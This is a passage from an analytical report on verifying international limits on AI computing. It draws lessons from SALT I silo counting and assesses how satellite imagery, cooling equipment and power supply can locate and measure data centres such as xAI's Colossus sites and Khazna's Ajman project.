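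The first dispute over launchers began in 1973, when the United States noticed that the Soviets were digging silos of an unfamiliar design at their missile fields. New launch silos would have violated the freeze. The Soviet Union said these were protected command centres for controlling launches. But they looked suspiciously like missile silos. According to the Heritage Foundation, they were cylindrical, with doors designed to blow away and suspension equipment like that in launchers.

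William Colby, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that the Soviets could strip the equipment out of such a silo and install a missile in about six months. If they put one of these silos with every group of launchers, there would be about 150, which would have increased the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1972 by 9 percent.

General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was a trick. The sites had tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, which would have made an expensive disguise. Duckett said the CIA had always believed the sites were command centres. But Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of SALT, wanted proof that they would never hold missiles, and Colby admitted he could not give it. Kissinger said the United States had suggested destroying the old command centres or fitting the new silos with a different door,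 and that the Soviets had not been very responsive.

The United States closed the matter in early 1977 after concluding that the silos were being used as command centres. The Heritage Foundation accepted that the Soviets were unlikely to have risked hiding 150 missiles this way, but asked whether they had dismantled the old command centres. If they had not, the new silos might have had an additional purpose.

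### Old launchers that came down late

The Soviet Union clearly broke the rules on dismantling. Under procedures that took effect in July 1974, it had four months from the start of a replacement submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling the older launchers. By early 1976 it should have dismantled 51 launchers, but it had not finished 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then.

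The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises, apart from minor discrepancies at some sites. Newspaper columnist Jack Anderson alleged in 1979 that the June assurance was a lie and that the launchers stayed in place until October. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* gives some support to each side. Of 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October 1976, at least 39 met the agreed standard. Dismantling was essentially finished at sites with another 20, though some equipment remained. That leaves up to eight unexplained. The 67 may include launchers whose deadlines fell after June, so the figures don't settle whether the June assurance was true.

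Much of the argument was about what counted as a dismantled launcher. The procedures were meant to ensure that restoring an old launcher would take longer than building a new one. A site can meet that standard with debris still on the ground, and Graybeal thought that monitoring every detail at nearly dismantled sites wasted intelligence resources. He believed the Soviets had violated the procedures, and this was the only clear violation he knew of, but he believed they never had too many launchers in operation.

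The same episode shows how an accurate count of hardware can still give the wrong total. In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviets to report six submarine tubes above their base level of 740, but the Soviets reported 23. McCrory said his staff had known of one more submarine that might have begun sea trials. His staff later confirmed the Soviet figure. Most or all of the 17-tube difference arose because the analysts were unsure whether a submarine they could see had reached the stage at which its tubes counted.

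A similar question came up over the limit of 62 modern submarines. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviets had 64 at sea. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats did not count yet because they had not had their sea trials.

### Nets, covers and shelters

American officials noticed a substantial increase in Soviet concealment during 1974. The Heritage Foundation describes canvas covers and planking over submarine yards at Severomorsk, in the far north-west, and similar camouflage at Khabarovsk in the east. The Soviet Union answered that it had covered such work long before SALT I, and the agreement allowed existing practices to continue. In early 1975 the United States concluded that the concealment was no longer spreading, but never claimed that it had stopped.

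Officials also showed President Ford photographs of nets at a missile test centre. The Soviets had removed one net, and underneath was only an earth embankment, because whatever had been there was movable. Colby then showed a picture of a rubber dummy submarine, which was recognisable as a fake because it had a bend in it. The CIA was not sure what the dummy was for. In 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting, and complained that it could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet Union denied that the agreement applied but took the net down.

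The Soviet Union had a comparable complaint about shelters over American silos. From 1962, the United States had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman silos to keep out rain and snow while crews worked. In 1973 it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos had a shelter at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. Graybeal called this the only legitimate complaint the Soviets raised.

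The United States maintained that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press account, wrongly reports that the Soviets then dropped the matter. They said that the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. In November 1978 they also complained that they could not tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the MIRVed Minuteman III, a problem that the shelters made worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II prohibited silo shelters that impeded verification.

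Retired American launchers caused trouble too. The United States still had 177 Atlas and Titan I launch sites, all out of service since 1966, and some were substantially intact. When the Soviets asked about them in 1975, the Americans answered that the sites were obsolete and outside the agreement, and supplied information to show that nobody could reactivate them quickly. Private buyers had acquired some of the silos. SALT II eventually exempted all 177.

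### What makes a good proxy

The launcher count did limit how many missiles a state could fire in the first salvo of a war, since a missile in a warehouse could not take part. A crew reloading a silo would have had to work at a place whose position the enemy already knew. Besides the risk of being caught, Graybeal listed other drawbacks to cheating, including delays to the weapons programme, extra expense and lower reliability if a state could not test a system properly. These drawbacks are serious for silos because they are large and full of specialised equipment.

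*SALT Treaties* judges that the Interim Agreement set only modest limits and was not a significant arms control measure. That seems fair for warheads, but the agreement did stop the rapid Soviet construction of silos.

The successes and failures suggest four tests for any proxy, and the silo does very differently on them.

1. The hidden item needs the proxy in order to be useful. The silo mostly passes. A large land-based missile needed some kind of launcher, but a mobile one would do, and a spare missile could wait for an empty silo, much as a stored AI chip could wait for a place in a server hall.

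2. Observers can see the proxy and recognise it. Silos do well here, since American analysts could count the finished ones almost exactly. Recognition was harder than detection. It took about four years to settle what the command silos were, even though nobody had hidden them.

3. The proxy takes a long time to build compared with how often observers look. The silo passes easily, because digging and equipping one usually took more than a year. Even the six-month conversion that Colby described would have left time for about three sets of close photographs, at the rate of six satellite missions a year that American planners had considered.

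4. Each proxy holds a roughly fixed number of the hidden items. A silo holds one missile at a time, so it passes as a proxy for missiles ready to fire. It fails badly as a proxy for warheads, because the same silo could hold one warhead or several, and the number rose with each new generation of missile.

The fourth failure did the most damage, and better satellites would not have prevented it. The United States could count every Soviet silo correctly in both 1972 and 1979, but the count would not show how many warheads the Soviets had added. SALT II tried to fix this by limiting the number of warheads on each type of missile. A ceiling on AI infrastructure would probably need a similar correction, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt.

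## Finding server halls and telling them from other buildings

The hard part of counting server halls is recognising them. American analysts could count finished Soviet silos almost exactly, partly because very little else looks like a missile field. A server hall is far larger than a silo and no easier to move, but from above it is a big flat-roofed building, and an industrial country has many of those.

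In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues put remote sensing first among the methods a state could use without another state's permission. They expected satellites to identify specialised cooling units. Epoch AI and others have since searched for AI data centres, which provides some evidence of how well this works.

### From a news story to a close-up

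Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with a news story, company announcement, social media post or permit application that mentions construction in a certain area. Its researchers first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, for example. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

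If the lead gives only a town or county, the researchers search the whole area using cheap images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 metres across, which is enough detail to show cleared land and, some months later, a new roof. In Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers noticed a large patch of newly cleared land. More detailed images showed buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

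This kind of matching works because large companies reuse their designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses these standard designs and the arrangement of buildings on a campus to confirm a site's identity. It also notes that identification can go wrong because a published address may belong to another building on the campus, or because a new site may not appear in the available images yet.

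The last step is to take a close-up image at 30 to 50 centimetres per pixel. A large cooling fan can be 5.5 metres across, which is about half a Sentinel-2 pixel. It is 11 pixels wide at 50 centimetres and about 18 at 30 centimetres, so an analyst can recognise it and count the fans around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) puts commercial prices for such images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay that, but it would still have to choose where to point them.

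Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. But its method depends heavily on leads to find sites, and a country that publishes no permits and controls its press would provide far fewer.

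The Federation of American Scientists considers the images poorly suited to finding data centres without other leads. It warns that even a very large data centre may look too generic to find unless the analyst already knows where it is.

A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which gives an observer time to spot it. The work follows a recognisable order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, walls, then cooling equipment and substations. A government could flag every large clearing in Sentinel-2 images and keep checking each one. But the list of possible sites would stay long for most of the construction period, because warehouses and factories also begin as cleared land and a data centre's most distinctive equipment arrives near the end.

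### Server halls, warehouses and factories

*Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) reports that large warehouse halls are among the simpler things for software to detect at 10 metres per pixel. A search for large roofs would therefore return thousands of warehouses along with any server halls.

What surrounds the building is more informative than the roof. If only trucks and loading areas line the edges, it is probably a warehouse. A server hall has the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation that Epoch AI looks for, and the Federation of American Scientists describes how each appears from above:

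- Cooling towers are rectangular blocks with a few large, round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of much smaller fans, which are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel.
- Backup generators are thin, regularly spaced rectangles without fans.
- An open substation is flat and grey, with thin steel frames that often throw sharp shadows.
- Gas turbines, where a site has them, are larger than the backup generators and have round exhaust stacks.

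No single feature is conclusive. Hospitals have chillers, factories have substations, and a substation beside a server hall may supply neighbouring sites. Analysts need to see several such features around one large building.

Some server halls are harder to identify because some of the usual cooling or power equipment isn't obvious from outside. Operators usually install water-cooled chillers indoors. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. In the United Arab Emirates, as in China, the substation may be inside a building.

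The Federation of American Scientists calls its descriptions guidelines rather than strict rules, and drew them mainly from American sites. They are therefore most reliable for American sites, which is a problem for an American government that needs to find sites in China.

Software can do part of the sorting. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on satellite pictures of infrastructure at 10 metres per pixel. The best model's F1 score for data centres was 77.6 percent, lower only than its scores for airports and railway stations. F1 combines the share of data centres that the model finds with the share of the sites it labels as data centres that really are. If the two shares were equal, the model would find about 78 percent of data centres, and about 22 percent of the sites it labelled as data centres would be something else.

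The same models scored below 40 percent on the two main types of substation, partly because they had to tell the types apart, and the two look nearly identical at this resolution. A low-resolution search therefore can't rely on finding the substation to confirm what the building is.

The data centre score also overstates how well the software would work in practice. Guthrie and colleagues compared data centres with facilities such as airports, power plants and sewage works, but not with warehouses, and they centred every picture on a known facility. In a real search, almost nothing in view is a data centre. Suppose a country has 200 server halls among 100,000 large buildings, and a program finds 90 percent of the halls but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. It would flag 180 halls and 998 other buildings. Analysts could check all 1,178 in close-up images, so the program would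 be useful as a filter, but its unchecked count would be nearly six times the true number of halls.

### AI halls, cloud halls and bitcoin mines

A ceiling on AI chips would also require observers to tell an AI hall from an ordinary data centre, such as one that stores files or hosts websites. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that satellites are unlikely to be able to do this. Both kinds of hall need cooling, backup power and a grid connection. AI racks use much more power in the same space, so a large bank of cooling equipment around a small hall suggests AI chips, but an observer can't see whether the heat comes from them.

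Public evidence of which data centres are used for AI is scarce, even without a hostile government trying to hide it. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled a list of 9,946 data centres worldwide and looked for direct evidence of AI hardware, AI workloads or purpose-built AI infrastructure. They found 451 candidates, of which 181 met their standard of evidence. They did not classify the rest as ordinary data centres, because a site may have AI chips without any public evidence of them.

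Xie and colleagues then trained a model to find other sites that resembled the confirmed AI sites in power capacity, rack density, type of cooling, efficiency and size. To test a selection rule, they compared how common direct AI evidence was among the sites it selected with how common it was in the whole test group. If 20 percent of selected sites had such evidence, compared with 5 percent of the group, the rule would have an enrichment of 4. It would be useful, but four-fifths of the sites it selected would still be unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the model as a screen, not as a way to settle what a site is. Several of its inputs, including rack density and efficiency, come from published information that satellite images can't replace.

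Cryptocurrency mines look even more like AI data centres from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest draw up to 500 megawatts. Mines run day and night, as AI data centres do, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from a utility's records.

Heat sensors don't solve this problem either. Scher and Thiergart suggest that infrared images could show which data centres are in use, because one in use may stay at a nearly constant temperature throughout the day. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) published an infrared image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The image showed working cooling systems and substations, which AI data centres also have.

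Backup generators might help tell AI data centres from cryptocurrency mines, since a mine that loses power mainly loses income and has less reason to pay for them. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. If that continues, generators will become a less useful way to tell them apart too.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two sites, one under construction and one in operation. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The study compares Khazna's statements with images taken over 18 months.

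| Date | Company statement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work has begun; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and disturbed ground, consistent with the start of work |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April |
| August 2025 | None cited | Steel framing close to complete, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
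| November 2025 | None cited | Substantial progress on the roof |

Khazna made its claim about the steel on 21 April, 18 days after the image of the unfinished foundations. Images from 28 May and 10 June reduce the doubt left by that gap, because they show what are probably concrete slabs still being laid. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the ordinary meaning the claim was about four months early. The original opening date was also unrealistic, and Khazna had moved it by more than a year within six months.

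Under a ceiling, a four-month error in dating a building could change whether it counted as finished on the day a freeze began. SALT I had the same problem with half-built silos. In the data centre case, the satellite images were clearly better evidence than what the owner said.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds about 200,000 GPUs. In an image from October 2025, analysts could identify the main hall, three substations, two kinds of cooling equipment, backup generators and gas turbines. The local utility had published the capacity of two of the substations. The third was about as big as the one planned for 150 megawatts, so the study inferred a similar capacity, which matched what the utility later announced. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site, based on the cooling equipment, was much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts.

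Images can also reveal a breach of the rules, as they did with the turbines. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. It began removing the extra ones after local complaints, and the October satellite image shows 12, within a new limit of 15. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could also have found the extra turbines, which seems likely because analysts could count the turbines in October. Rival states would have to rely on satellites, because a government can refuse to let planes fly over its territory.

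Both cases are good evidence that satellites can check what a company says about a declared site. Because both began with a known address, they don't test whether anyone could have found Ajman or Colossus without being told about them.

### How size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their estimate rests on a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, whose data centre classifier recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed the four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

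Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent if there were only ten such sites, or 97 percent if there were a hundred. They also don't give a false alarm rate. This matters because a program that labelled every building a data centre would also have found all the large ones.

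The four misses are weak evidence too. A program with an even chance of recognising each small site would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. And since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real cut-off could be well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single study. They say the study shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

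Their stronger argument is about cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the site.

| Site size | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
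| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor condensers | Similar units serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a building this small is therefore unusual enough to investigate. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so they can't be used to find 1-megawatt sites.

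The number of candidates also grows as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A state could exploit this by spreading its chips over many small sites. All these estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide anything.

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, well above the 10-megawatt figure, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without the usual signs. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power that it has missed. Ten megawatts is probably a fair estimate of the smallest site an analyst can recognise in a good image of the right place, but the smallest site that a search of a whole country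 can reliably find is likely to be larger.

Whatever the cut-off is, it depends on heat rather than the number of chips, so the largest site that can escape notice will hold more H100-equivalents as chips do more computing per watt.

### A silo and a server hall compared

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military versions of the technology from civilian ones. The second, integration, is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their work to AI.

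Limits on fixed missiles are easier to verify than limits on biotechnology. A missile silo has almost no civilian use, and its owner has no commercial reason to build one. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits the factory may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI computing between the two, because a large cluster of chips is a visible industrial installation but can serve shoppers, scientists and armed forces. The server hall is much closer to the fermenter in how hard it is to tell military from civilian use. The same chips can run a commercial service in the morning and a military program in the afternoon, with no change to the building. Even the Soviet command silos had some physical differences from launch silos, but there may be none between civilian and military server halls.

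An infrastructure ceiling would limit all AI halls whatever their purpose, so observers would not have to tell military halls from civilian ones. They would still have to tell AI halls from cloud halls and bitcoin mines, which is hard.

Integration with civilian business is harder to avoid. The SALT I freeze took no customers from any company, whereas a ceiling on server halls would restrict businesses in both countries, and they would lobby for exemptions. Integration also makes doubtful cases harder to settle. If satellites can't show what is inside a hall, inspectors may have to go in, and they could learn how a company organises its most valuable work or how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided most of this risk by counting launchers, which they could do without visits. Server halls could be counted the same way only if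 the agreement covered every large data centre, including many with few or no AI chips.

### A room, a building or a campus

Negotiators would also have to decide what to count. Khazna's plan for Ajman has 20 data halls on one site, most or all of them apparently under one roof. The site could count as 20 halls, one building or one campus.

Rooms are the hardest unit to count by satellite, because the roof hides the walls between them. Analysts may be able to work out the planned rows of racks from images of the foundations, but only if they get a clear picture before the roof goes on. The owner can also rearrange the interior later.

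A campus is easier to see but difficult to define. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not they are networked together. That is sensible for a database, but using it in a treaty would lead to disputes over who owns what. In the Ohio business park, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have sites close together. A state could turn several nearby campuses into one by putting them under a single operator. It could also keep enlarging a campus without adding to the count.

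Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, a set of annotated satellite images, shows a campus in Virginia where one building was already running, judging by the coloured smears its turning fans left in the image, and the site of another was only cleared land. A count of campuses would not reflect this difference. A count of buildings would include the second one when it was finished, or earlier if the agreement had a rule for unfinished buildings like SALT I's rule for silos.

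Buildings are therefore probably the best unit for a satellite to count. They have visible edges and stay in place, and analysts can date their construction. But buildings have no standard power capacity. One of 2,000 square metres can draw 10 megawatts and Ajman is meant to draw 100, so two states with ten buildings each could differ tenfold in electrical power. A ceiling on the number of buildings alone would give both states an incentive to make each one as large as possible, so the agreement would have to list the buildings and limit their combined power.

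## Measuring a site from its cooling and electrical supply

To enforce a limit on the combined power of a list of buildings, each state would have to measure the other's buildings from outside. Cooling equipment is the best place to start, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Their switches warm up as charge passes through them, and the signals that leave the building by optical fibre carry almost no energy. A hall whose computers draw 100 megawatts therefore gives off about 100 megawatts of heat.

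The operator has to remove this heat as fast as the chips produce it. If the air alone absorbed 100 megawatts of heat in a hall of 200,000 cubic metres, it would warm by about 25°C in a minute. Chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how much computing it can sustain. The site may be doing less computing than its cooling allows, since an operator can install more cooling than the chips need.

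### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from satellite images of its cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint. Epoch AI compared these features with manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the features are good predictors of how much heat a unit can remove. It uses one statistical model for cooling towers and another for air-cooled chillers, in which capacity depends on the number of fans. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene, for example, has 24 fans.

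Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power capacity = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because some of the cooling removes heat from power supplies and lighting instead of the computers. Epoch AI reasons that a site's cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total power capacity, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

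### Checking the model at Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates from these features that the building has a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower.

A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers rate this equipment in "cooling tower tons". One ton corresponds to a flow of 3 gallons a minute and removes 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat an hour, which is 4,396 watts. The conversion is:

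144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the permit gives a flow of water, and converting that to heat means assuming how much the water cools. The conversion assumes 10°F (about 5.6°C), which is how much three gallons a minute, or about 1,500 pounds an hour, cools when it loses 15,000 BTU an hour. If Google's engineers had designed the towers to cool the water by 12°F, the same flow would carry away 20 percent more heat.

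Converting cooling capacity to IT power adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's usual peak PUE for Google is 1.2, so the cooling overhead could be between 1 and 1.2. The building's IT power would then be between 175 and 211 megawatts, and its total power capacity between 211 and 253 megawatts. An overhead of 1.1 would give 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 megawatts of total capacity. Someone who knew the cooling capacity exactly but not the overhead would still have a range of about 20 percent.

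### How large the errors are

Even with the manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the fan speed its designers chose, according to Epoch AI. A faster fan moves more air and removes more heat, but a photograph doesn't show the fan's speed.

In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. For other sites, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of a different reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips. Epoch AI also calculates that any given estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

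The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. The factor of 1.4 is therefore a better guide to the model's accuracy at an unfamiliar site, particularly one in a country that publishes little information.

Some of the error would cancel out in a national total. If a country had 20 sites of equal size and the errors were independent, the estimated total would have about an 80 percent chance of being within 8 percent of the truth. But the errors wouldn't be fully independent, because companies reuse designs. An analyst who misjudged one model of chiller would make the same mistake at every site that used it.

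Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for those of evaporative cooling towers. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air across closed coils, so a cooling tower fan represents much more cooling than a similar condenser fan. The resulting estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that added 50 percent to the estimate for a smaller site could easily go unnoticed.

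Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI has to use other evidence for them, such as permits or the number of chips. This would be a serious gap in a treaty that measured power by counting fans, because a state could fill such halls with chips without adding to its total.

Operators can also leave cooling equipment in place after they stop using it. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed the chillers at the original Colossus and was relying on cooling towers. An analyst who counted disconnected chillers as well as the towers would overestimate the site's cooling capacity. SALT I had a similar problem with old launchers, and a limit on cooling equipment would also need a rule for when a unit no longer counts.

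### Colossus 2 in January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, was operational. He called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later Epoch AI reported, based on satellite images, that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and probably wouldn't reach a gigawatt until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 megawatts.

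Epoch AI mentioned winter because a chiller can remove more heat in cold air than on the hottest day of summer. Its conclusion would have held even if the model had been wrong by the full factor of 2, since the site would then have had 700 megawatts of cooling, still well below a gigawatt.

The later timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how the site grew:

| Date | What the images show | Estimated IT power |
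|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts; gas turbines not fully connected | No figure |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 megawatts |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of air-cooled condensers almost complete; two more apparently under construction | 239 megawatts |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running; second about half complete | 490 megawatts |
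| 15 June 2026 | Roof of a third building half complete | 946 megawatts |

Two separate counts of the chillers agree closely. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers by 22 August 2025 and estimated roughly 200 megawatts of cooling. Counting the units seems reliable, at least with sharp images, and most of the uncertainty comes from converting the count to megawatts.

By these estimates, the site had 350 megawatts of cooling in January but only 239 megawatts of IT power. xAI was installing cooling for its next group of chips before those chips were running. An observer who used cooling capacity to measure computing would have overestimated the site's computing by up to 46 percent.

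The IT power figures also depend partly on the owner's statements. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed that the first group of about 110,000 processors had about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean server power and adds its standard 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts. The same method gives the June figure of 946 megawatts, from 830 megawatts of server power. Estimates were about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment alone and about 900 from the turbines. These are close enough to make the company's figure believable, but a rival state that distrusted the company would have to use the lower, less certain estimates.

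Epoch AI's own forecast was also too optimistic. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of total power capacity in February. The revised date of May was much closer. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, the site's total capacity would have been about 690 megawatts in early April and 1,320 megawatts in mid-June.

xAI doesn't seem to have answered Epoch AI's analysis publicly. The closest thing to an answer is SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its 2026 share sale, which claims that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". But it gives approximately 1.0 gigawatt as the compute power of both Colossus sites together, and it dates from months after Musk's post. Epoch AI puts the original Colossus at 340 megawatts of IT power. Adding that to Colossus 2's 239 megawatts in January gives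 579, or about 810 megawatts of total capacity at a peak PUE of 1.4. Musk's announcement was therefore premature even if he was counting both sites and their cooling.

### Substations, turbines and backup generators

The electrical supply sets a second maximum, since a site can't use more power than its grid connection and its own generators can deliver. The easiest supply to measure is a grid connection whose capacity the utility has made public. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus'* (Mathews, 2025) reported in January 2025 that xAI had requested 150 megawatts for the original Colossus, that the utility was reviewing a request for another 150, and that xAI had paid for a substation.

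xAI later had 300 megawatts of grid power at that site. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, also identified 12 gas turbines there, each with a capacity of about 16.5 megawatts:

300 + (12 × 16.5) = 498 megawatts

Dividing the total by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 356 megawatts of IT power. This is within 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 340 and consistent with the "more than 300" megawatts stated by Anthropic, which rents the site. Cleanview also found 119 large batteries with a combined capacity of roughly 120 megawatts. They don't belong in the total, because a battery can only return power that the grid or the turbines have already supplied. Including them would raise the total by 24 percent.

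Colossus 2 is harder to measure because most of its power equipment is away from the server hall. xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at the ground around the hall would miss them. The number of turbines also grew quickly. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, described the build-up in a letter to Musk that cites court documents (Pallone, 2026). He wrote that a consultant for xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator in August 2025 that the company planned to have 16 temporary turbines. By his account, there were 18 on the site by the end of that month, at least 27 by early January 2026, 57 by 9 May and at least 60 in June.

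Thirty of those turbines arrived between 24 March and 9 May. They are on trailers, so installing them takes far less work than building a conventional power station or a missile silo. An observer who photographed Southaven every three months could have found twice as many turbines as in the previous photograph. Operators can also bring in mobile cooling units, and Epoch AI thinks Colossus 2 may need some to reach its projected 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in 2027.

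A turbine's presence doesn't show that it can supply power. On 8 September 2025 Epoch AI judged that the turbines at Southaven were not fully connected. At around the same time, SemiAnalysis described seven 35-megawatt turbines there as operating, 245 megawatts in total. The company's consultant had told the regulator to expect 13 online by early September. The difference between none and 13 matters if a treaty counts only working equipment, and it would be hard to settle from photographs.

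The company says the 60 turbines can generate at least 1,445 megawatts, 53 percent more than Epoch AI's June estimate of IT power. Cooling and other overheads might explain most of the difference. Some of the turbines may also be spares, since an operator that relies on its own generation needs to keep running while it repairs a unit. The company also has permits for 41 separate turbines for a permanent power plant. If it installs those before removing the temporary ones, the site's generating capacity will rise for a while with no change in its computing.

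Backup generators are a weaker guide to capacity. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for them, which lists their number and the power each can supply. A hundred 3-megawatt generators could keep a 300-megawatt site running, but the site could be smaller if some are spares, or larger, since the biggest AI sites increasingly have too little backup to keep everything running in a power cut. Epoch AI therefore checks generator capacity against other evidence.

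### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

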